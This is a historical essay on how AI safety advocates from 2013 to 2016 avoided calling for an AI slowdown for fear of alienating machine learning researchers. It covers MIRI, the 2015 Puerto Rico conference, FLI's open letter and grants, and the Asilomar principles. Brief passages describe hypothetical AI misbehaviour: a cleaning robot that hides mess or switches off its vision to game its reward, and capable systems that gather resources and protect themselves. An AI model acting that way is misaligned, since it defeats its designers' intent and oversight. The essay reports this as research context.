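# The fear of alienating machine learning researchers and its effect on calls to slow AI

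## AI safety advocates and machine learning researchers before 2015

From about 2015 to 2022, many people who worried about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) avoided publicly calling for its progress to slow. One reason was the fear of alienating machine learning (ML) researchers, the scientists and engineers in universities and companies who build AI systems that learn from data. This alienation fear was that calls for a slowdown would make them hostile to AI safety work and its advocates, at a time when that work needed the researchers' labour and good reputation.

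AI safety research is work to make AI systems, especially very capable future ones, behave as intended and not cause catastrophe. Capabilities research is work to make AI systems more capable rather than safer. Slowdown advocacy means publicly asking for AI progress, or some dangerous part of it, to slow down, pause or stop. On the broad reading in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, this includes demanding that nobody build a certain kind of system until it is safe, because that implies slower progress. A request only for more safety research does not count as slowdown advocacy.

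### Who worried, and why they needed the field

Before 2015 the people who studied catastrophic risk from AI mostly worked outside the field that was building it. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. At Oxford, the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the concern most fully. A few computer scientists shared it, most notably Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. They feared that a very capable system would pursue whatever goal its designers had specified, even if they had got it slightly wrong. Such a system would still have reason to gather resources and protect itself, because both help with nearly any goal.

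The organizations working on AI safety were tiny. The charity evaluator GiveWell's overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), puts MIRI's 2014 revenue at $1,237,557 and the Oxford institute's yearly budget at about $1 million. Very little of the attention to the problem came from people with substantial expertise in machine learning.

How much that mattered was in dispute. In October 2013 MIRI's leaders met three sympathetic critics to debate strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoc in biophysics there and later a founder of the AI company Anthropic. In the published transcript (MIRI 2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem, so MIRI should simply do the research itself. He wanted a community of people who did that work,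 and cared less about gathering people with influence over somebody else's project. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, had more reasons for technical work, including that academics took it more seriously than strategy papers. Steinhardt said that building safety in from the start would require the least technical safety research but much more outreach to persuade developers, whereas safety measures that could be added late would require less persuasion but far more research.

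Machine learning researchers would either do the safety research themselves or have to use it, so somebody had to win them over unless MIRI built the first advanced AI itself. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it would be relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard.

Safety advocates were also less persuasive because they lacked credibility. Karnofsky recounts in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that for years he found MIRI's ideas interesting but gave them little weight, mainly because nobody with relevant-looking expertise endorsed them. He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to state. A commenter under the forum post *Reframing the Problem of AI Progress* made a similar point more rudely, telling the Singularity Institute's supporters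 that they looked like a doomsday cult to a typical person and that publishing recognised AI work would help. The reply was that publishing such work would also speed AI up.

### Why mainstream researchers had not engaged

In January 2014 GiveWell began a short investigation into this silence. Karnofsky wanted to know whether it reflected "justified confidence that action is not needed now" or a failure to act when action might well help. By June he guessed that it reflected a failure to act.

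In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), Russell gave the fullest explanation of why most AI experts had not worked on long-term risks. The subject had long belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Most experts worked on near-term problems, and studying abstract long-term risks would have taken time from that work. There was no technical framework for studying the question rigorously, so even a willing researcher had no obvious place to begin. Experts were also deeply invested in the benefits of better AI, so some took claims of risk as an "attack on the field" by people who disliked technology. Only this defensiveness is a form of hostility. For the other reasons, researchers saw nothing there to work on, and more polite advocacy would not have changed that.

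Other senior researchers were calm about advanced AI. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, thought it was probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years and ranked computer viruses and privacy above it, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University doubted that machines would improve themselves in a runaway chain reaction. But he said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) that the field accepted safety as a legitimate object of study, while funding agencies preferred work on capabilities. He expected research grants to raise academics' interest in safety.

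Karnofsky had the impression that many researchers lacked concrete reasons to dismiss the risk, but were uninterested in MIRI's topics or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious. The evidence is thin, consisting of a few conversations with senior professors, as paraphrased by GiveWell, and what he heard from friends in the field. Still, it suggests that researchers were more embarrassed or indifferent than angry. GiveWell paused the inquiry when it learned of a conference on the same subject, held in Puerto Rico in January 2015.

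### A field wary of alarm

AI researchers had reasons to dislike alarming talk. Their field had twice lost much of its funding, first in the 1970s, after a critical report to the British government and cuts by American defence funders, and again from the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems collapsed. Researchers call these periods AI winters. Both followed promises that the field had failed to keep, not fears that AI would become too capable, so their connection to safety is indirect. Researchers learned from the winters that their funding depended on what outsiders believed about AI, and talk of superintelligence could look like one more wild claim, and one that made AI sound threatening.

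In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Mitchell, Dietterich and Andrew Ng, later one of the best-known figures in machine learning. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz explained that he convened the panel because the field would sooner or later have to make some sort of statement, given "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people worried about intelligent machines.

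*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) was mostly reassuring. It reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, and about any large-scale loss of control. The group looking at these fears suggested outreach to explain "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and to teach people outside the field about AI's promise. Panellists did see value in research on verifying how complex systems behave, which would reasonably count as safety research.

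The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 during a voluntary halt to some experiments on recombinant DNA. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell, declined to follow this precedent of scientists pausing their own work. They wrote that the biologists had faced an urgent, fast-moving situation, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which its own scientists found somewhat disappointing.

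David McAllester was less relaxed than others on the panel. He told a colleague that machines could out-think humans within the next couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually, according to *The Singularity* (2009), a blog post by a computer scientist who knew several of the panellists. The blogger also complained that the newspaper's front-page article read a bit like "a bad science fiction story". In that article, Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 meeting, warned that opposition hardens when scientists wait too long to talk to the public, as it had over genetically modified food.

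In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that in 2009 the warnings had come from outside AI and the panel had felt they were "too alarmist". Five years on, he saw a change of sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers, which he attributed mainly to technical progress, as machines had finally begun to see and hear. If he was right, researchers changed their attitude because of their field's own results, and the way critics spoke to them mattered less than people who fear alienating them suppose. Selman nonetheless preferred safeguards to restrictions. He thought the field could agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technologies would be much harder.

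By 2013, relations between AI safety advocates and machine learning researchers were visibly improving. On 9 August, Russell chaired a panel subtitled "What if we succeed?" at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Beijing. The Future of Humanity Institute (2013) announced the speakers, who included a past president of AAAI and Sebastian Thrun, developer of Google's driverless car, as well as one of the institute's own fellows, Anders Sandberg. In his opening slides, *The Future of AI*, Russell wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last.

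Bryson (2013), a panellist, recalled in *IJCAI 2013 Panel* that the discussion was "intense but cordial". The speakers had feared that nobody would come on a Friday afternoon after the last contributed papers, but the hall was fuller than for many plenary lectures. In the late 1990s Russell had run a workshop on similar questions and concluded that most people in the field did not care. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, though, and Thrun was extremely optimistic and seemed to want people not to be afraid. When an audience member asked what the panel recommended, Bryson recalled, Russell urged the field to think hard and get its act together as biological weapons researchers had, and to do better than the physicists. The biological weapons example could suggest restraint, since the United States gave up its offensive programme, but Bryson's account contains no proposal to slow AI research.

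The warnings became famous in the second half of 2014. In August Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX, speculated in a tweet that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Entrepreneur, *Elon Musk*). In October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's "biggest existential threat" (Kedmey, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, 2014). In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race" (BBC, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*). AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared his scenario to the *Terminator* films.

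Neither man asked anyone to slow down in these remarks. Musk came closest when he said, in the longer quotation in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, that he was leaning towards "some regulatory oversight", national or international, to prevent something very foolish. Any irritation the warnings caused was therefore a reaction to alarm from famous people outside the field, and is only indirect evidence of how researchers would respond to a request to stop.

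A researcher could be irritated by the rhetoric about AI risk and still be concerned about the risk, as Dietterich was. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, an essay for the website Edge, Dietterich (2015) objected to rhetoric suggesting that AI researchers were handling a kind of "Smartonium" that might go off if enough of it collected in one place. He then argued that people must limit the resources and autonomy that automated design systems can pass on to the machines they design. GiveWell thought it premature to advocate regulation, and guessed that outsiders would see less need for it if computer scientists visibly paid more attention to the risks. On that view, safety research could even be in the field's interest.

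### The fear as a chain of claims

The alienation fear sounds like a single prediction, but it needs five things to be true:

1. Safety advocates publicly ask for AI progress to slow.
2. ML researchers hear this as an attack on their work.
3. They turn hostile to safety research as well, and not only to the request.
4. Safety research loses recruits, access to the people building AI, and credibility.
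5. That loss outweighs any time the advocacy gains.

Someone could accept that researchers would resent a call to slow down and still reject the fear of alienating them. The resentment might be limited to the people making the call, it might do little harm, or the call might be worth making despite the harm.

Few people called for slowing AI before 2015, so there is little evidence of how the fear of alienating researchers affected such calls. In one early exchange, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), Muehlhauser supported trying to "accelerate AI safety research and decelerate AI capabilities research". Pei Wang of Temple University worked on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with something like the breadth of the human mind, which was then a small field separate from mainstream machine learning. He answered that a ban based on imaginary risks would damage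 humanity as much as risky research would, and that nobody had enough evidence to ask others to decelerate. Yet he called it "perfectly fine" for Muehlhauser to promote his own line of research and recruit people to it.

Wang resisted the request without turning against safety work. He did think poorly of the institute's programme, but this was because he expected an AI's goals to change with experience, so that safety would depend more on educating the system than on designing its goals. He would presumably have said so even if Muehlhauser had never mentioned a slowdown. Later cases are hard to interpret for the same reason, since a researcher who rejects both a slowdown and safety research may have rejected safety research first.

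Hostility toward a person can spread to a cause. In *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, described an ML researcher whose very low opinion of Yudkowsky extended to everything the researcher associated with him. The researcher's example was an old text about who should program the first self-improving AI, which they thought a crank had written. Kaufman's account covers only one researcher, who was put off by apparent crankishness, and it mentions no call to slow AI.

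Karnofsky's years of reluctance show that a lack of endorsements could keep a funder away. The effect of alienating researchers on recruitment is less clear. If Dietterich was right that grants would draw academics in, money could make up for some lost goodwill.

Whether the time gained would justify the loss of goodwill is the hardest part to judge, and it depends heavily on when one expects dangerous AI. If it is several decades off, as Mitchell thought in 2014, a short delay achieved that year would help little, while a research field that starts with a few dozen people has a long time to grow and a lot to lose from a bad start. If it is a few years off, goodwill has less time to produce results, and each extra year is a larger share of the time remaining. A public call might also gain no time at all, in which case even a small loss of goodwill would not be justified unless the call did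 some other good.

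## The 2015 Puerto Rico conference and the "beneficial AI" framing

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit less than a year old, organised the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 to win over machine learning researchers. Its founders were the physicists Max Tegmark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthony Aguirre; Tegmark's wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark; Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student; and Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype. Tegmark recalls in *Life 3.0* (2017) that about thirty students, professors and others attended a first meeting in March 2014 and broadly agreed that the first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream.

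Tegmark saw the field's attitude as an obstacle. Mainstream researchers, he writes, had often dismissed talk of AI risk as "Luddite scaremongering" meant to hold AI back. (The Luddites were English workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and their name is now an insult for people who seem to oppose technology.) Many of the AI researchers he knew who did worry kept quiet for fear of looking like "alarmist technophobes". The fear is that calls to slow AI will alienate researchers, but on Tegmark's account researchers heard such a call in any talk of risk. Safety advocates therefore had to sound hopeful to get a hearing, and Chita-Tegmark insisted that the institute's name be as unlike "Doom & Gloom Institute" as possible.

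### How the organisers attracted AI researchers

Tegmark expected eminent researchers to hesitate to attend a conference on a controversial subject, run by outsiders they didn't know. So the organisers held it at a beach resort in midwinter, charged nothing, kept journalists out and gave it "the most non-alarmist title" they could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Roughly 70 researchers came to San Juan, according to Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

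Tegmark thought that what helped most was teaming up with Stuart Russell, who brought other leaders of the field onto the organising committee. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members, nine of whom worked in AI. They were Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig of Google, Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the reassuring AAAI panel of 2008–09, Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI, Murray Shanahan, a professor of robotics at Imperial College London, and Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of DeepMind, an AI company that Google bought in 2014. The other two were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Nobody from MIRI or Bostrom's institute sat on the committee, although Yudkowsky and Bostrom both took part in the conference. A researcher who thought MIRI cranky could therefore accept an invitation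 from Norvig or Rossi without endorsing MIRI.

Participants could not share anybody's talk or remarks without permission. FLI said that it set this rule, and held the conference without journalists, to allow "candid and constructive discussions". If worried researchers were staying silent to protect their reputations, confidentiality was an obvious way to help them speak, and it also let sceptics concede a point without the press reporting it. The organisers kept the event private until it was over. A member of the forum LessWrong remarked on this in *Slides online from The Future of AI*, while celebrating that concern about AI risk was "going mainstream".

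The organisers left the most contentious subject, a possible intelligence explosion, until late in the programme. Saturday began with four review talks, on law, economics, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and the long-term future, with Russell giving the last. The afternoon session was about how to get the economic gains from AI while limiting the damage to workers. On Sunday morning Hassabis, Tom Mitchell and Dileep George of the company Vicarious spoke about whether and how anyone would build human-level AI. A note in the programme deferred questions about what would happen afterwards, and about whether machines would have goals, to the four o'clock session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave talks in that session, and Yudkowsky was on the panel. Monday was for law and ethics, including who should be liable when a self-driving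 car crashes.

By Sunday afternoon the participants had spent a day and a half on jobs, law and technical progress, which researchers could discuss without feeling accused of anything. The session's title also left "fiction" open as an answer. The organisers may have been easing sceptics in, but Tegmark explains the title, the venue and the guest list, not the order of the sessions, and Russell had already raised the long-term question on the first morning.

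Some of the talks were unsettling. Tallinn described watching a DeepMind system master the arcade game *Breakout* so efficiently that it shocked him, and called it "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin", according to CBN Brasil's *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World’s Brightest Minds* (2015), a repost of a Wired report. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), argued passionately that digital life was the natural next step in evolution. When Russell mentioned the belief that only Luddites who know little about AI worry about it, the audience laughed loudly. But the audience had agreed to spend a weekend on the subject, so their laughter is poor evidence of what people who did not attend thought.

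Tegmark also reports a poll of the AI researchers at the conference. Their median guess for the arrival of human-level AI was 2055, and some thought it would take hundreds of years. If human-level AI is forty years away, a research programme seems sensible and a halt premature. For that reason alone, many participants may have had no interest in slowing AI, whatever they thought other researchers would tolerate.

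### The open letter

The organisers circulated an open letter at the conference, according to a participant's note on the Future of Humanity Institute's site, and published it on 11 January. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is short and mostly optimistic. It opens with recent successes in speech recognition, image classification and self-driving vehicles. The signatories write that the potential benefits are huge and might include the end of disease and poverty, so it is worth studying how to reap them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommend more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", and explain that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document lists research topics in computer science, law and economics.

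The words "risk", "danger", "safety" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the letter. It did not call for regulation or tell anyone to stop what they were doing. The fear of superintelligence was left to a section of the attached document, where readers irritated by the subject could ignore it.

The letter also leans slightly in favor of speed. It describes a "virtuous cycle" in which, once AI is good enough to sell, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, which attracts investment and pays for more research. The letter presents this loop as good news, although someone who wanted AI to slow down could describe it as the problem. It treats rapid progress as a reason to start safety research soon.

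The wording also avoided blaming researchers. The signatories described work on AI's benefits to society as "a significant expansion of the field of AI itself", which had until then mostly studied techniques without regard to their purpose. This invited AI researchers to extend their field, whereas earlier warnings had seemed to accuse it. Russell had pointed out that a willing researcher had no obvious place to begin. The list of topics offered dozens, some of them close to existing work in computer security or formal verification.

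Over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter by the day of publication, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, signed it, as did all three founders of DeepMind, the president of AAAI, and Ilya Sutskever, then at Google. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hawking also signed. By the time AAAI reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine, the list had grown to nearly 7,000, including many AAAI Fellows. FLI's page now gives the total as 11,251.

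This largely solved safety advocates' credibility problem, which had kept funders like Karnofsky away. Musk, who had been an outsider talking about demons a few months earlier, immediately cited the researchers' support. He remarked in Wired's report that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important, and added, "I agree with them".

According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, signed the letter but also called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". These positions were consistent because signing the letter committed him to so little. Tegmark compares a modest investment in safety research to home insurance, which makes sense even for somebody who thinks a fire unlikely. A person has to be much more worried to support slowing a technology they expect to do great good, and more worried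 still if that technology is their career. Nobody asked the signatories whether they supported slowing AI, so their signatures don't show whether they did.

### What "beneficial AI" meant

"Beneficial AI" became the usual name for this approach, which treats safety as part of making AI succeed rather than as opposition to it. Tegmark summarized the letter's goal for the field as creating "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". The hope was that AI researchers would come to see safety as civil engineers see keeping bridges up, as part of their work rather than a separate and faintly hostile activity.

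Tegmark sets out the position most fully in *Life 3.0*, where he divides opinion about advanced AI into camps. Digital utopians such as Sutton expect superhuman AI and welcome it. Techno-sceptics think it is centuries away and that worrying about it now is silly. Members of the beneficial-AI movement think it could well arrive this century, and that safety research makes a good outcome more likely. Tegmark takes these three camps seriously. He places the Luddites, who are convinced the outcome will be bad and oppose AI, outside them.

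This scheme has no obvious place for someone who hopes for a good outcome and thinks slower AI development would make it more likely. They agree with the beneficial-AI movement about nearly everything, but many readers would have grouped them with the Luddites. The framing won acceptance by distancing the movement from opponents of AI. Whether or not Tegmark intended it, this made a slowdown look like something only those opponents would want.

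The framing also depended on having plenty of time. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, was unusually open about this. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015), he wrote that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and perhaps centuries, "But we need that time". He wanted to use the decades well and did not ask for more. If human-level AI turned out to be closer than the experts thought, though, his reasoning would support trying to gain more time.

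### How the press reported the letter

The letter contained very little alarming material, but some journalists still made it sound alarming. Popular Science singled out the BBC and CNET, and complained that news outlets were presenting the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in AI research. The claim about reining in research matters most here because it presented a request for more research as advocacy for slowing AI.

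Other reports mixed alarm with accuracy. Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* has an alarming headline, but its text explains that the signatories were not calling for a ban. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* has a calm headline, but the line beneath it mentions AI "developing beyond human control", a phrase with no equivalent in the letter.

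Selman and Krakovna, who were both involved in the letter, complained to Popular Science about the press coverage. Selman said the popular press always went for the extreme angle of superintelligence taking over. He and his colleagues were trying to show that "it's not that big of a worry for us", and that a few people could usefully study it. He was more concerned about systems that pursue a high-level goal in ways their designers never anticipated, or a mortgage company's software that digs too far into an applicant's data. Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had focused almost entirely on superintelligence. She said FLI had wanted to show that AI researchers were "a community of responsible people".

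Their dismay shows how much the organisers cared about not seeming hostile to AI, but it isn't evidence that the field would have turned on them. Both were angry with journalists, and neither backed away from safety research. Thousands more people signed after the coverage. This is weak evidence against the fear of alienating researchers, since anyone about to sign could check the text and see that it contained no such demand.

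Selman's reassurance was also incomplete. Popular Science soon updated its article to admit that it might have underplayed FLI's interest in superintelligence, because Musk had just announced a $10 million donation and warned of outcomes from which civilisation might never recover. Selman and Musk had signed the same letter and spoken in the same session. "Beneficial AI" was broad enough to cover both men's views, which was much of its appeal, and a newspaper could describe it correctly by quoting either of them. Selman later sounded less relaxed. In The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), he said that AI systems were very powerful "and we cannot understand their impact".

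### The grants

Musk had made his pledge at the conference on 4 January. A photograph in *Life 3.0* shows him moments later with Tom Dietterich, by then president of AAAI, who shared his excitement, according to Tegmark. Dietterich had expected grants to bring academics into safety research. According to *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015), FLI began taking applications on 22 January from AI researchers and from people working on related questions in economics, law, ethics and policy.

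In July 2015 FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applications. Reported funding totals differ because they count different things. Musk gave $10 million, while the first round of grants came to about $7 million, some of it from Open Philanthropy. In an interview with Tegmark for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin and Harris (2022) credit him with overseeing $9 million in Musk-funded research grants, which probably includes a second round of about $2 million in 2018.

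Even $7 million was several times what MIRI and Bostrom's institute had to spend in a year. That much money makes the effect of the framing harder to judge. Nearly 300 teams applied within months of the conference, perhaps because the friendly tone had made the subject respectable, or perhaps because grants were available. Both probably contributed, and no evidence from 2015 separates their effects.

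### Agreement without a slowdown

In spring 2015, safety advocates argued that AI researchers disagreed about risk much less than newspapers suggested. Russell, Horvitz and Tegmark all stressed this in April on the radio programme Science Friday, where Horvitz said that reports of his disagreement with Bill Gates were overblown (Galef, 2015, *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday*).

The blogger Scott Alexander made the longest case in May, in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. He was responding to articles claiming that outsiders like Musk worried about AI but real researchers did not. He listed ten eminent living researchers, including Russell, Legg, Sutton and David McAllester, who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its dangers. He then argued that sceptics and believers hardly disagreed. As he read them, sceptics kept saying that human-level AI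 was nowhere near and that "if you start demanding bans on AI research then you are an idiot". Alexander agreed wholeheartedly with both points, and said the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. He thought both sides wanted a few bright people to begin preliminary work, and neither wanted to panic or ban research.

His strongest example was LeCun, whom he called probably the most vocal sceptic. LeCun thought the singularity was remote enough to write science fiction about, but he also said that people should think about an AI uprising, design precautions and set up ethics panels, even if the risk was very unlikely and far off. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), published on FLI's site, Krakovna recommended the post and concluded that researchers agreed "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

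Alexander chose his ten people because they had made strong statements, so the list doesn't show how common their views were, and he thanked people from MIRI and FLI for their help. He acknowledged that the two sides still disagreed about whether the field could wait and deal with the problem when it arrived. They could agree on other points because both had ruled out restrictions on research. A safety advocate who wanted restrictions would have undermined the argument and, by Alexander's account, looked like an idiot to the sceptics.

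That is good evidence of a norm among safety advocates in 2015, but weaker evidence of self-censorship. Alexander thought AI scientists were weighing the need for early work against the danger that hype would start "a giant backlash", which is close to the fear of alienating researchers. But he presented his own opposition to bans as a sincere opinion.

### Safety as ordinary machine learning

In June 2016 the framing got its most successful technical expression, a paper called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its six authors worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Among them were Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, who had debated strategy with MIRI in 2013, and Paul Christiano, whose share of the work one of the FLI grants supported. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated five research problems with an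 imaginary cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster, and nobody told it to care about vases.
- **Reward hacking.** Designers reward the robot for seeing no mess, so it switches off its vision or covers the mess up.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should bin a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but its owner can't supervise every decision.
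- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, without ever trying a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** It learned its habits in an office, and some of them are dangerous on a factory floor.

Reward hacking is a small version of Bostrom's worry in *Superintelligence*. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that debate but said that accidents could be discussed productively without such extreme scenarios. A doctoral student could now work on AI safety with standard methods and publish at the usual conferences without having to tell colleagues whether they feared for humanity.

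Work of this kind makes a slowdown seem unnecessary in another way. A company that solves these problems has a robot it can sell. Commenters on LessWrong had pointed out years before that useful research by respectable authors could speed up AI, which is a concern for anyone who thinks it is moving too fast.

### The Asilomar principles

FLI held a larger follow-up conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. According to Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017), a two-day workshop for grant recipients preceded the conference, which lasted two and a half days. The guests were more varied than before. In *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Alexander recalls sharing a car from the airport with two computer science professors, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and a United Nations chemical weapons inspector.

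LeCun and Bengio came. So did Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and Andrew Ng, who accepted an invitation from people worried about AI even though both had complained that such worry could hold it back. Page had argued with Musk late into the night at a party in July 2015, and one of his main concerns was that paranoia about AI would delay a digital utopia. Ng told Tegmark that worrying about AI risk was a potentially harmful distraction that could slow AI's progress. Tegmark recounts both conversations, and they are the clearest signs from these years that influential people in AI saw talk of risk as a threat to their work. An open call to slow down would presumably have bothered them more.

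The organisers kept only the principles that at least 90% of participants supported, which left 23 on research, ethics and longer-term issues. Two have names that suggest restraint. Under "Race Avoidance", teams developing AI "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Two companies could follow this and still race as fast as they liked, provided neither cut corners on safety. Careful work takes time, so a team that followed the principle might well go slower, but the drafters didn't say so. "Capability Caution" is about forecasting, and advises against strong assumptions about how capable future AI could become, since experts disagree.

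The principle that comes closest to limiting AI covers systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth. Developers must put these systems under "strict safety and control measures". This is arguably slowdown advocacy on AI Impacts' broad definition, since a developer who couldn't meet the measures would have to wait. At least nine in ten participants supported the principle, many of them leading AI researchers. So researchers would accept a condition on progress, at least when it applied to hypothetical systems and didn't affect anyone's current project.

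The 90% rule also made anything bolder very unlikely. A proposal to slow AI in general would surely have failed with Page and Ng attending, though there is no record that anyone made one.

### Whether the organisers ruled out slowing on purpose

Tegmark openly describes the effort to avoid alarm. The goal in Puerto Rico, he writes, was to move the conversation "from worrying to working", so that people would stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on research they could start right away. At the time, he wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015) that what people did about AI was a more interesting question than what they thought about it. When a Washington think tank accused the movement of stifling innovation that December, Russell and Tegmark (2015) denied that the movement wanted to slow AI in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*.

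By 2017 Tegmark had considered slowing AI and rejected the idea. In an interview with GeekWire, he described a race between the growing power of AI and the wisdom to manage it, which could be won by slowing AI or by gaining wisdom faster. He thought slowing technology was "both unrealistic and perhaps undesirable", so he wanted governments to fund more safety research.

FLI's president did not mention upsetting researchers. If his reasons are taken at face value, the fear of alienating researchers explains FLI's tone and guest list, but FLI was silent about slowing AI because he thought slowing wouldn't work and might be a mistake. These motives are hard to separate, however. Someone who needed researchers' goodwill in 2017 had good reason to call a slowdown undesirable whatever he privately thought, and it may have looked unrealistic partly because researchers would resist. No organiser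 describes wanting to call for slower progress and holding back. Because of the confidentiality rule, organisers could have discussed this in San Juan without any record of it, so the idea that FLI suppressed a demand for a slowdown remains a guess.

It is also unclear how much the careful presentation achieved. Tegmark credits the consensus in Puerto Rico to the sunshine and wine, or perhaps to the time being right. Selman had noticed attitudes changing before FLI held any conference, and attributed the change mainly to technical progress. A blunter conference that month might have failed badly, or it might have drawn fewer people and still produced a similar letter.

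When he spoke to Wiblin and Harris in 2022, Tegmark was gloomier. He still said he had organised the Puerto Rico conference to make AI safety mainstream. But AI had advanced faster than he had hoped, through enormous systems that nobody understood well, and he called this his worst-case scenario. He found it "hard to envision" humanity stopping for a while to work out how to make such systems safe, because there was so much money to be made. FLI publicly asked for a pause less than nine months later.

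## The ITIF panel and the Luddite Award, 2015–2016

In 2015 a Washington think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), accused people who warned about advanced AI of Luddism, although their movement had asked for more safety research, not slower progress. ITIF promotes policies that speed up innovation and opposes limits on what companies may do, according to Silicon UK. A handful of technology companies provide most of its money, according to *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post from the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity. ITIF's founder and president, Robert Atkinson, has a doctorate in city and regional planning and writes books about the economics of innovation. He was a policy analyst, not an AI researcher, so his hostility is at best indirect evidence of hostility among AI researchers.

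### The panel of June 2015

ITIF held a public discussion on 30 June 2015. In the invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?*, ITIF mentioned the worries of Elon Musk and Bill Gates alongside a year of films about robot villains, and asked whether the danger was real. It also gave the opposing view that such fears were "hyperbolic nonsense, ungrounded in reality and detrimental to technological progress".

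Atkinson sat on the panel with four guests: Stuart Russell; Nate Soares, by then the executive director of MIRI; Manuela Veloso, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon; and Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. The guests had ties to the beneficial-AI movement. Krakovna (2015), in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*, noted that Russell was on FLI's board and that both he and Veloso had received FLI grants.

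According to InsideSources, Atkinson said that the country should double or triple its AI research because AI would relieve poverty and cure diseases, and that apocalyptic talk pushed in "the exact opposite direction". FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he accused some of the panellists of advocating Luddism. He also rebuked them for earlier statements that "suggest to policymakers and suggest to the media that we could all die".

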